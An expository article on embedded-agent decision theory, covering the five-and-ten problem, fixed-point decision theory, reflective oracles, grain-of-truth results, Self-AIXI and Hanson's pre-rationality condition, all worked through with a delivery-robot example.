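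Epsilon-exploration, in which the robot occasionally picks a bill at random, lets it learn from experience that taking the ten pays $10. Once it has learned this, a 1 per cent chance of taking the five costs it 5 cents per choice on average. The robot must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it may treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

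An agent can lose far more than 5 cents by experimenting. Garrabrant notes that an agent that explores will sometimes do something it can't undo, such as shutting itself off. An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft as a one-off fault, so stealing seems profitable when the applicant tries it. If the applicant then made a habit of stealing, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire someone else.

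The last repair is to keep the robot *logically uncertain* about its choice, meaning that it has its full code but doesn't know what the code will output. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know, so they already have some of this uncertainty. A robot could preserve this uncertainty by finishing its comparison of the options before it works out which one it will choose.

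This makes the robot give up a true and available fact about itself, without guaranteeing that its estimates for the other option are good. The robot also has to avoid learning the same fact indirectly. In Garrabrant's example, two agents with the same code each choose between five and ten dollars, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Even if each agent ignores any proof about its own choice, it can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the five, conclude that taking the ten would earn nothing, and take the five.

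### Choosing which belief to make true

The repairs so far all limit what the agent knows about the choice it is about to make. Abram Demski's *FixDT* (fixed-point decision theory) takes the opposite approach and lets the agent choose by settling on a belief about what it will do. Demski credits the name to Garrabrant.

The agent starts with a function f, where f(p) is the probability the event would have if the agent believed it with probability p. The agent's final belief must be a fixed point, where f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. If there are several, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

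Suppose the robot's belief that it will take the ten controls its hand directly. The hand contains two relays, each of which closes with probability p, independently of the other. If both close, the hand takes the ten, and otherwise it takes the five. So

$$f(p) = p^2$$

If the robot is 90 per cent confident of taking the ten, it takes it only 81 per cent of the time, so that belief isn't a fixed point. The only fixed points are certainty of taking the five, which gets the robot $5, and certainty of taking the ten, which gets it $10. *FixDT* recommends certainty about the ten, and the hand takes the ten. In this model, predicting and choosing are the same step, much as they are for Joyce.

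The robot has to know how its hand responds to its beliefs, and Demski is pessimistic about whether it can always learn this. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One is the truth, f(p) = p². The other is that the chance of taking the ten is always half of whatever the robot believes. Averaging them gives

$$\frac{p^2 + p/2}{2}$$

and the only probability that this rule leaves unchanged is 0. The robot becomes certain of taking the five and takes it every time. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the evidence never tells them apart.

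Different wiring can remove the problem. Suppose the hand takes the ten if *either* relay closes, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The true rule still has the same two fixed points, 0 and 1. If the robot again averages the true rule with the halving hypothesis, the best belief it can settle on is 1/2. At that belief, the hand takes the ten 3/4 of the time, as the true rule predicts, while the halving hypothesis predicts 1/4. The robot therefore shifts weight to the true rule and moves towards certainty that the hand will take the ten.

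Demski calls a fixed point *attractive* if nearby beliefs produce outcomes closer to it, and *repulsive* if they produce outcomes further away. Certainty about the ten is repulsive when both relays must close and attractive when one is enough. He expects that agents can learn only attractive fixed points, and these may be the bad ones. In his example, a news network forecasts bank runs, and viewers' reactions always produce about 5 per cent more runs than forecast. Honest corrections keep pushing the forecasts up, but if the network deliberately lowers them instead, viewers may learn to adjust them back.

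In a review posted under *FixDT*, a reader sees nothing wrong with restricting an agent to attractive fixed points, and sketches how such an agent could learn which of two systems it controls. For a created agent, though, whoever wired the hand has largely determined which options the agent can learn to choose. Demski considers designing the wiring so that good outcomes are always attractive, but objects that the hand would then make much of the decision itself.

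### When the file contains the answer

The robot's file could contain a prediction of what it is about to choose. Suppose the programmer ran the robot's code in a simulation of this morning's choice and recorded the result, "short route". If the simulated robot had no such entry to read, the real robot may choose differently after reading it. To be sure the entry is accurate, the programmer has to simulate the robot reading that same entry. Whether she can find an accurate entry depends on how the robot responds to what it reads.

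| What the robot does after reading the entry | Entries that would be accurate |
|---|---|
| Takes the route in the entry | Either route |
| Takes the other route | Neither route |
| Takes whichever route it judges better on other grounds | Only that route |

If the robot follows the entry, whoever writes the file makes its choice for it, and if it does the opposite, it makes the entry false, as the lamp did with the announcement. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that full information about a free agent won't always be enough to predict what it will do, even if the agent uses no randomness. In the robot's case, the limit applies only to predictions that reach the robot.

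A robot that chooses on other grounds can read a true entry and still decide well, as long as it leaves the entry out of its comparison. It should estimate each route's travel time from the doors and the distances. If it took the entry as certain and asked what would follow from taking the other route, it would face the five-and-ten problem again.

One commenter under *Decision Theory* suggests that an agent could examine its algorithm and see that it takes the ten. Vladimir Nesov replies that the agent also needs a response in case it finds that it does not take the ten. The robot likewise needs a response to whatever entry it finds in the file. If the entry is "long route" and the robot can see that the short route is better, it should take the short one. An accurate programmer would then never write "long route", because the robot would make the entry false.

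The robot can still use the file for other purposes while it decides. Suppose the entry records that the simulated robot found both doors unlocked and then chose the short route. If the simulation copied the real doors, the entry is evidence that the real doors are unlocked. A separate scheduling program can also use the forecast to book a charging point near the route's end.

The entry is harder to disregard if someone else has acted on it. If the thief has read a copy of the file, the robot can infer from "short route" that he is waiting there. The robot would do better to take the long route, but if the programmer had foreseen that, she would not have written "short route". The robot then has to ask whether its choice now can count as a reason for what she wrote earlier, which is also the issue in Newcomb's problem.

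## Formal models of agents that predict themselves

A robot trying to avoid a thief who predicts its route has to predict what the thief will do. His behaviour depends on what he expects the robot to do, so the robot needs a model of a world that includes itself. Several researchers have defined mathematical agents with such models and asked whether the agents' predictions can be both consistent and accurate.

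### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, each weighted by its prior probability, and updates the weights using what it observes. If the true hypothesis is on the list with a starting weight above zero, the learner's predictions almost certainly converge to the true probabilities, even if the world keeps changing. Meulemans and colleagues build on this classic result and on a limit to the total error. If the true hypothesis has starting weight w, the learner's total expected surprise exceeds that of a predictor who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a starting weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the learner runs.

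The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this condition, which researchers call a *grain of truth*, in 1993. It is hard to meet when the world contains other learners. Suppose two robots cross the same building every day, and each wants the route that the other doesn't take. Each considers only two hypotheses about the other, that it always takes the short route or that it always takes the long one. Each robot's best strategy is then to study the other's record and take whichever route is more likely to be free. If both do this, the true description of each robot is missing from the other's hypotheses.

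Adding the missing policy to the first robot's list changes what that robot expects, and so changes its best policy. The second robot's list may not include this new best policy. Adding it changes the second robot's best policy, which the first robot's list may then lack. The additions end only when a list already contains the best policies of agents who use that same list.

AIXI has this problem too, although its list includes every computable environment. A program can approximate AIXI's predictions from below, with estimates that only rise towards the right value, but no program can do the same for AIXI's choice of actions. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any world on the first AIXI's list. The first AIXI might still predict the second well, but the convergence theorem no longer guarantees it. An agent that also predicts its own actions faces the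 same difficulty even when it is alone, because the true hypothesis has to include the agent.

### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) accounts for an agent's limited resources by replacing Turing machines, which have infinite tapes, with programs that have finite memory. Current physics puts the information capacity of our universe at no more than 10¹²⁰ bits.

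Hibbard's agent has to judge whether acquiring more computing power would be worthwhile. It learns the value of actions from its own record. An ordinary planner instead values an action by simulating what it would do afterwards, but a slow agent can't do this for an upgrade because it would have to simulate a faster version of itself.

For each past action, the agent adds up the utilities it has received since, discounting later ones, and scales the total as if the sequence had gone on forever. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before, and the agent has received a utility of 1 on each of three steps. The discounted total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. Dividing by 1 − (1/2)³, or 0.875, gives 2, the discounted total of an endless run of 1s.

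The agent adds these values to its record alongside its observations. It then looks for a short program that makes the whole record likely. Because the record includes the values, the program has to model how the agent's values arise as well as how its environment behaves. The agent uses the program to value each possible next action a:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{r} \rho(\text{value of } a = r \mid h'a)\; r$$

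Here h is the history so far, h′ is the same history with the values added, and ρ is the program's probability for each possible value r. The agent predicts the value its later record will contain for each action, averages over the possible values, and takes the action with the highest average.

Hibbard compares this with chess. A chess program's rating rises fairly predictably with the number of moves it searches ahead, so engineers can estimate how well an improved program will play before they build it. His agent could similarly learn how much its utility rises when it gains resources. It considers only its next action, so it doesn't need to assume anything about what it will later become. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also proposes the framework as a way for an agent to avoid being predictable to others.

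Hibbard wants designers to define utility in terms of the model that the agent learns, partly to stop the agent from deluding itself about its environment. This definition can become circular, because the utilities depend on the model, the model depends on the values in the record, and those values depend on the utilities.

Real agents can only approximate their models, but approximation does not remove the circularity. Suppose a simplified agent's values can only be 0 or 1, and its utility function gives 1 if the model predicts 0, and 0 if the model predicts 1. Rounding cannot make the prediction match the value, just as no announcement could match the lamp. In Hibbard's paper, approximation is the reason the agent has to learn its values. He also treats it as a danger, because a utility function that relies on an inaccurate model may depart from what the designers intended.

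Hibbard removes the circularity by having the utility function use the agent's model from an earlier time step. For example, Monday's model determines Tuesday's utilities, which then enter the record used for Tuesday's model. Each quantity depends only on earlier ones, so the agent can compute them in order.

The delay makes the definition workable but doesn't guarantee that the agent will predict itself correctly. If the simplified agent's utility function reverses Monday's prediction of Tuesday's value, Monday's prediction is wrong, and so is the prediction on every later day. A designer is unlikely to choose such a utility function, but the example shows that accuracy needs a separate argument, and Hibbard doesn't prove that his agent's predictions converge to the truth.

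### Reflective oracles

If two programs each predict the other by running it, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), let the programs consult an oracle instead. In computability theory, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers a certain type of question, including questions that no program can answer. The best-known oracle determines whether any given Turing machine will halt, but it covers only ordinary machines. Questions about machines that consult this oracle require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A *reflective oracle* answers questions about machines that consult that same reflective oracle.

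The machines can toss coins, and each outputs 0 or 1. A question names a machine M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For a machine that always finishes, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of a yes.

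Let M be a machine that obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem and queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. M outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if the oracle answers no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. Suppose 1 − x is above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, so x = 1 and M never outputs 1, which contradicts the supposition.
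2. Suppose 1 − x is below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, so x = 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − x is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time. Its rules allow this because the probability equals the threshold.

M always does the opposite of the oracle's answer, yet no answer breaks the rules. If M asks about a threshold of 0.7 instead, then by the same reasoning M outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and the oracle answers yes 30 per cent of the time. The oracle's task is easier than that of the robot that had to announce the lamp's state, because the oracle answers questions about a probability rather than a particular outcome.

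A machine can also use the oracle to measure a probability to any precision by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It first queries whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

*Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle can follow these rules for every machine at once, but the rules don't always determine its answers. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The rules allow the oracle to always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes half the time. They also leave some answers open for machines that may never finish. For example, if a machine runs forever without any output, the oracle can treat the machine's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0 to 1.

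### Putting the agent on its own list

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gave their agents a list of possible environments that contains every environment a machine with a reflective oracle can simulate. They proved that, for any prior over this list that a program can approximate from below, a machine with the oracle can carry out the best policy.

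The best policy is therefore no harder to compute than the hypotheses on the list, so the list includes worlds containing agents that use that policy. Each such agent has a "grain of truth" about others as powerful as itself, meaning it gives their actual behavior a nonzero prior probability, and no one has to keep extending the list to cover missing policies.

However, no program can serve as a reflective oracle. Leike and his co-authors showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches each correct answer. But the program can't generally compute how close its current guess is. A robot with a deadline may therefore have to act on a guess that is still far off.

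In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, which keeps a second list of hypotheses, this one about its own policy. It chooses its next action on the assumption that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. At first, it plans only one step ahead. Once it has learned to predict its own one-step planning, planning one step on top of that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. The researchers showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that this second list includes its actual policy, and they didn't prove that a suitable list exists.

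Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues answered that question in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They used a reflective oracle to construct a self-predictive agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. They also extended reflective oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs and gave actions and observations separate types.

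An agent can have its own policy on its list and still act badly. Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, can fail to converge to the best policy even when they have a grain of truth. Their counterexample disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues, who expected another of their own assumptions to hold for all reasonable lists.

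### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, so its own actions are evidence only about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead uses a single set of hypotheses about both. Each hypothesis, called a *universe*, gives probabilities for the agent's next action and its next *percept* (an observation and a reward). The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as after percepts.

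Suppose the programmer tossed a coin to choose between two programs, A and B, and installed the chosen one in both the delivery robot and a second robot. The delivery robot hasn't opened its file, so it gives probability 1/2 to the universe where both robots run A and 1/2 to the one where both run B. If it sees itself take an action that only A would take, it learns that the second robot also runs A.

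Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by the *degree of functional similarity*:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\, w(\nu)}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, ν is its environment (including any other agents), and w is the agent's prior. In the example, S is the logarithm of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2), which is 1 bit. If the programmer had tossed a separate coin for each robot, S would be 0.

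The limit on prediction error changes by the same amount. The true universe has weight 1/2 in the robot's joint model, so the total error is at most 1 bit. If the robot treated the two programs as independent, the true combination would have weight 1/4 and the limit would be 2 bits. These are only upper limits, so the actual errors might be equal. But the researchers also prove that the joint model's error is never larger than the independent model's when averaged over the universes according to the agent's prior.

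To choose an action, the agent predicts what it will observe given that it takes each possible action, then plans using those predictions. In a simple case where every universe is deterministic, considering an action rules out the universes in which the agent doesn't take it. The agent picks the action for which the remaining universes have the highest average reward. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

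This method requires every action to have a probability above zero. Otherwise the agent would have to divide by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. The researchers call this requirement a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to meet it.

### What a shared origin lets an agent infer

Agents made by the same process may behave alike, and Meulemans and colleagues add that agents without a shared origin may independently reach similar solutions to similar tasks. An agent that is uncertain about these common causes should treat its own behaviour as evidence about the other agents.

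Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two robots each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each robot cares only about the current round. The robots are exact copies but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same pool.

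Let c be a robot's current probability that the other is a copy, and p the probability that a robot that isn't a copy would cooperate. The expected rewards are:

- for cooperating, 2c + (1 − c) × 2p
- for defecting, c + (1 − c) × (1 + 2p)

Cooperating is better by 2c − 1, so each robot cooperates once c is above 1/2, whatever p is.

The robots use the same rule and see matching records, so they always act alike, and every matching round makes it more likely that they are copies. Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, when the other robot did too. If the robots are copies, the record of mutual defection has probability m, because only one draw from the pool has to match it. If they are independent, both draws have to match it, so the probability is m². It follows that c is above 1/2 exactly when

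$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

Before the first round, m is 1, so the robots cooperate only if α is above 0.5. Suppose α is 0.2, and m falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the first three rounds. The threshold for α then falls to about 0.33, 0.23 and 0.17, so the robots defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round onwards, without exchanging messages or reading each other's code. But if a tenth of the pool would always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.1, and robots with α of 1/11 or less defect forever.

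The outcome therefore depends on α, which is part of the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours a high α, because describing two copies of a program takes little more text than describing one. They prove that under every prior of the type AIXI uses, where shorter programs get more weight, some agents and environments are connected, with no upper limit on S. Roughly, if two agents share a million-bit program, describing them together saves about a million bits. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that any two actual robots are similar or that α is high enough for them to cooperate.

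An agent could also cooperate because it falsely believes that its own cooperation *causes* the other robot to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe such an agent. With a strong enough prior for this belief, it behaves just like the agent that suspects it has met a copy. Nothing it observes contradicts the belief, since the two robots' actions always match. Cooperation therefore doesn't prove that an agent has understood its shared origin.

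### What the theorems guarantee

If the agent has a grain of truth about the universe that contains it, its predictions of its percepts and its own actions almost surely converge to the true probabilities, so its self-model comes to match the policy it follows.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent acts as well as it can by its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the behaviour and beliefs of these agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents repeatedly play the same game, see every action, know their own rewards, and have both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Mutual cooperation between copies is one example, and mutual defection can be another.

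This guarantee is much weaker when agents don't know how rewards work. The researchers prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, a robot might always take the short route because it wrongly believes that the long one leads to disaster, and so never find out that it is wrong. Its predictions about what actually happens, including those about itself, can all be correct.

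The theorems also need a list that includes the agent. One construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, extends the reflective-oracle method to universes. It is a predictor ρ that averages over all universes whose machines can consult an oracle about ρ. The oracle answers whether ρ, given some history, assigns the next bit a probability above p. ρ therefore covers universes whose inhabitants also use ρ, and a consistent version of it provably exists.

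A reflective oracle allows agents to have different priors and to plan ahead without limit, but it can assign arbitrary outputs to machines that never finish. With the reflective universal inductor, such machines add nothing to the prediction. However, all its agents must share one prior, and the number of queries each machine makes must be fixed in advance. Its agents can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, though they can increase that number over time.

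Meulemans and colleagues compare their agents to foundation models, large AI models that can predict both what they will observe and what they will do. A model trained on data from agents that predict each other can output a prediction without simulating an endless series of predictions. The comparison is an analogy, not a result about existing systems, because the convergence theorem assumes exact Bayesian updating with a grain of truth, which a trained network only approximates.

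### Whether these agents represent how they were made

| Agent | What it represents about itself | How its origin can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's agent | The values that followed its past actions | Through its observations |
| Agents with reflective oracles | The output probabilities of machines, including its own | Through the environments on its list |
| Self-AIXI | Which policy it follows | Only as information about its environment, separate from its policy |
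| Embedded universal agents | Its actions and percepts in a single model | Through connections between its policy and its world |

All four models mainly represent what the agent does now. Embedded universal agents come closest to representing how they were made, because a universe can include a cause that shaped both the agent and the things around it. One program for such a universe might simulate the programmer, her tests and her coin toss, and then the robot's life. Another might produce the same actions and percepts without a programmer. If both programs give every history the same probability, the model counts them as one universe and adds their weights, so the agent cannot learn from experience which account of its origin is true.

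The formula for functional similarity has no term for an origin either. It captures any connection in the prior between the agent's policy and its environment, and Meulemans and colleagues note that such a connection need not come from similarity. They expect connections because of a shared creation process, but the agent can use a connection without knowing what produced it.

The robot can still learn about its origin from its file, because the file is a percept. If it trusts the file and reads that the programmer installed the same code in a second robot, the robot becomes nearly certain that the two are copies. This changes what it expects the second robot to do.

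If the robot instead reads about the coin toss that set its beliefs about the doors, it can come to predict, correctly, that it will act like a robot that started at 2/3. This is possible because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, the true universe depends on the agent's own prior, which helps determine how the agent acts. But conditioning on the toss changes the robot's belief about the doors only if its prior already connected the toss with the doors.

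## What an agent should believe once it learns how its beliefs were made

The delivery robot can read that a coin toss set its figure of 2/3 for each door and still keep that figure without breaking any law of probability. Many people feel that it should change its mind anyway. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives a starker case, in which someone stuck a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior. If you knew this, you would probably want to reverse the change. Hanson's 2006 paper turns this intuition into a formal condition on priors.

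### Giving a prior an origin

In the standard model, each agent i has a prior pᵢ over a set Ω of possible states. Agents can be uncertain only about things that vary between states, and the priors are fixed for the whole model. The priors are therefore *common knowledge*, meaning that every agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. No set of states in such a model represents the possibility that an agent received a different prior, so no agent can assign it a probability.

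Hanson solves this by enlarging the states. A *pre-state* (ω, p) combines an ordinary state ω with a list p of the priors that the N agents received. With two astronomers, two candidate priors for each, and two possible sizes of the universe, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pre-states. An ordinary event E, such as the universe being finite, becomes the set Ẽ of all pre-states in which E happens.

A *pre-prior* qᵢ assigns probabilities to pre-states. It belongs to an imaginary pre-agent, which stands for what agent i would consider reasonable to believe before anyone learned who had received which prior. It can include beliefs about genes, upbringing or programmers. Hanson's *pre-rationality* condition then amounts to

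$$q_i(\tilde{E} \mid p_1, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

The left side is the pre-agent's probability for E after it learns which priors the agents received. The right side is the probability of E under agent i's own prior. An agent's prior must therefore equal its pre-prior updated on the assignment of priors. The condition covers every assignment the pre-agent considers possible, including those that never happened. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

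Two theorems follow directly from the formula.

- **Theorem 1.** In qᵢ, once pᵢ is known, E is independent of everyone else's prior. Only pᵢ appears on the right side, so changing another agent's prior can't change the left side.
- **Theorem 2.** qᵢ(Ẽ | pᵢ) = pᵢ(E). The pre-agent therefore treats agent i's prior as direct evidence about E.

Each has a corollary. If E is equally likely whether agent i received prior P or prior P′, then P(E) = P′(E). The same equality holds if E would have been equally likely had agents i and j exchanged these priors.

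### Two astronomers

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose the first gives a finite universe a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. Suppose also that the first astronomer's pre-prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the actual assignment of priors and 1/2 to the one in which the two priors are swapped.

Pre-rationality requires her pre-prior to give a finite universe a probability of 0.8 if she received the first prior and 0.3 if she received the second. By Bayes' rule, she must then believe that her chance of receiving the first prior was 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent, if the universe is finite, and 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7), or about 22 per cent, if it is infinite. She therefore has to think that the process that gave her a prior depended on whether the universe is finite.

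The second astronomer must believe the same about himself. If he also treats the two assignments as equally likely, he must think that, if the universe is finite, *he* had a 73 per cent chance of receiving the prior that favours a finite universe and she had a 27 per cent chance. The astronomers agree about the data but disagree about the process that gave them their priors. If either of them accepted that an exchange of priors was equally likely in both kinds of universe, their priors would have to agree, by the second corollary. Hanson's title, "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes", summarises this result.

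Hanson cares about common priors because they limit disagreement. Suppose one agent tells another, "I expect your next estimate to be higher than mine." If they share a prior and both reason perfectly, the second will correct for the warning, and the first can no longer expect the estimate to be higher. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* points out that people often expect to keep disagreeing after such a warning. Whether this makes them irrational depends largely on whether rational agents can have different priors.

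### Siblings and an optimism gene

Suppose a brother and sister each have an equal and independent chance of inheriting their mother's gene for optimism or their father's gene for pessimism. The sister inherits the optimism gene and believes the family shop has a 0.7 chance of surviving the year, while her brother inherits the pessimism gene and puts the chance at 0.5.

By Mendel's rules, the gene a child inherits has nothing to do with the shop's prospects. The sister's pre-prior must therefore make the shop equally likely to survive whichever gene she received. By the first corollary, the optimistic and pessimistic priors must then give the shop the same chance of survival, but they give different ones. To keep her probability of 0.7, she would have to believe that she was more likely to inherit optimism when optimism was justified.

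A child has no beliefs about Mendel at birth, so Hanson adds background information B to both sides of the condition:

$$q_i(\tilde{E} \mid p_1, \ldots, p_N, \tilde{B}) = p_i(E \mid B)$$

If B is the facts of genetics, the siblings' priors must give the shop the same chance once each sibling conditions on those facts. Hanson allows that a prior may depend on the average attitudes of the species, but this wouldn't justify differences between its members. Similarly, he argues that if children copy their priors from the adults around them, standard theories give little reason to think some children are better than others at picking out the accurate attitudes.

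### The coin-toss robot

Wei Dai's counterexample, as *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* retells it, is the programmer's coin toss with a later coin in place of the doors. On heads, she makes a robot that expects the later coin to land heads with probability 2/3, and on tails, with probability 1/3. Her toss lands heads. The robot reads about the toss and accepts that it was fair and has no connection with the later coin. A natural pre-prior for this robot is:

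| | Later coin lands heads | Later coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's toss lands heads | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Programmer's toss lands tails | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The robot's beliefs meet the ordinary standards of probability. Its four probabilities add up to 1, and it conditions correctly. Given that the programmer's toss landed heads, the later coin has a 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3 chance of heads, which matches the robot's prior. No set of bets that the robot considers fair will guarantee it a loss.

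Pre-rationality fails in the second row. Given that the programmer's toss landed tails, the table gives the later coin a 2/3 chance of heads, but in that case the robot would have received a prior of 1/3 for heads. To satisfy pre-rationality, the second row would have to read 1/6 and 1/3. The robot would then believe that the two tosses were connected, although the programmer has told it they are not. Seeing the later coin land heads would raise its probability that the programmer's toss had landed heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

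If both possible robots existed, a bookmaker could profit from their disagreement. The bookmaker could sell the heads robot a bet that pays $1 if the later coin lands heads, and the tails robot a bet that pays $1 if it lands tails. Each robot would pay up to 67 cents, so the bookmaker could collect about $1.33 and would pay out $1 however the coin landed. The robots would lose money as a pair, but each would consider its own bet fair and the other robot foolish.

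### Whether the condition assumes a rational maker

Wei Dai objects that an agent can satisfy the condition only by believing that a rational process created it. The formula partly supports him. A prior chosen by a toss carries no information about the later coin. But if the programmer had tested that coin and installed 2/3 because it seemed to favour heads, the prior would reflect her test results, and the robot would be right to treat it as evidence.

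Hanson replied that he didn't see the condition as closely tied to whether an agent had a rational creator. For him, the point was to take account of information about how one was created. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski interprets this as a two-stage proposal. An agent first learns about the arbitrary part of its origin, such as a random gene, and adjusts its beliefs to remove the effect. It is then pre-rational with respect to the remaining influences, which it treats as rational.

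On this reading, the robot can satisfy the condition even though a coin toss determined its prior. If it would revise its probability to 1/2 after either result, its corrected prior no longer varies with the toss, and it can accept that the two coins are independent. Wei Dai's objection holds for the prior the programmer installed but not for the corrected one. The objection still applies to any influence the robot can't identify, because the robot would have to trust that influence without knowing whether it should.

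Wei Dai also argued that if agents should correct beliefs that came from an arbitrary process, they should correct their goals too, and would all end up with much the same goals. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, while preferences are about the agent, so a preference can reasonably change when the agent changes but the world doesn't. Demski shares the intuition that averaging beliefs with someone can be reasonable where averaging values isn't, but notes that the boundary between beliefs and values is fuzzy.

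### Agents that have no pre-prior

No actual agent starts with a pre-prior. Hanson introduces it as a construction on top of the agent's beliefs to state his condition, and Demski asks why an agent that has never had one should care. One answer is that the pre-prior describes the agent's existing beliefs about what would have happened if it had received a different prior. Demski doubts that this is the right way to formalize the idea, because it raises the difficulties of reasoning about things the agent knows to be false. An agent that is certain which prior it has assigns every other prior probability 0, so conditioning on one of them means dividing by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem.

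He would prefer a condition that uses only the agent's own prior. An embedded agent may be better able to use such a condition than Hanson's ideal agents. Before it opens its file, the delivery robot may not know which number the programmer installed, so it can give each possibility a probability above zero.

A commenter on Demski's post asks for a more practical justification of pre-rationality, one that shows how a pre-rational agent does better than one that isn't. He imagines people who roll a die at birth for each of many propositions and take a tenth of the number rolled as their prior probability. The average prior is 0.35, and he sees no reason to prefer it to one's own roll because he considers both worthless. Another commenter replies that averaging removes random variation without adding bias, which lowers the expected squared error.

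The coin-toss robot's squared error is the square of the gap between its probability for heads and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Suppose the later coin lands heads. The heads robot, which gave heads a probability of 2/3, has an error of (1/3)², or 1/9, and the tails robot, which gave it 1/3, has an error of (2/3)², or 4/9. Their average error is 5/18, or about 0.28, and it is the same if the coin lands tails. A robot that believed 1/2 would have an error of 0.25 in either case. So before she tosses, the programmer should prefer to install 1/2, whatever she believes about the later coin.

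The robot calculates differently after the programmer has installed 2/3. By its own probabilities, keeping 2/3 has an expected error of 2/3 × 1/9 + 1/3 × 4/9, or about 0.22. Moving to 1/2 would raise this to 0.25, so the robot expects the correction to make it less accurate. The argument for averaging is good from the programmer's position before the toss, but it gives the robot a reason to change only if the robot agrees to judge from that position. Pre-rationality adds this requirement to the ordinary rules of probability.

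The programmer's advantage also depends on how she measures error. The participant who defends averaging notes that Yudkowsky has rejected this kind of argument and offered a different measure under which it fails. The participant replies that most realistic measures are *convex*, meaning that the error of an average belief is never greater than the average error of the beliefs being averaged.

### How the robot could move to 1/2

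Hanson advised Wei Dai that an agent that wants to be pre-rational and has a reasonable pre-prior should replace its prior with the one the pre-rationality condition specifies. Wei Dai pointed out that the heads robot would still end up with 2/3, because its pre-prior gives the later coin a 2/3 chance of heads whether the earlier toss landed heads or tails. The heads robot would consider only the prior it would have received on tails to be faulty.

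Wei Dai suggested using symmetry to resolve the disagreement. The two possible robots are mirror images, so if the heads robot reasons its way to 1/2, it can infer that the tails robot would have reached 1/2 by the same reasoning. Any other number would leave them disagreeing. For example, if the heads robot settled on 0.6, the tails robot would settle on 0.4 by the mirror image of that reasoning.

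Symmetry is less helpful when the possible priors aren't mirror images. If the programmer's toss had chosen between 0.9 and 0.5, the robot could average them to get 0.7, but nothing about the later coin supports 0.7. Averaging removes the effect of the toss, but the robot's belief still depends on which two numbers the programmer chose. The AI with the drunk programmer, abramdemski's introductory example, is worse off because it doesn't know which optimism setting would suit the world.

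Demski's robot with cosmic-ray damage has an easier task because its designers prepared it for such damage. Suppose one memory cell holds the probability that a bridge is open, and a ray changes it from 0.9 to 0.1. When the robot finds evidence of the hit, it conditions on that evidence in the ordinary way, relies on the rest of its memory instead of that cell, and moves its probability back towards 0.9. The sentence "a cosmic ray hit this cell" plays the same role as Hanson's B.

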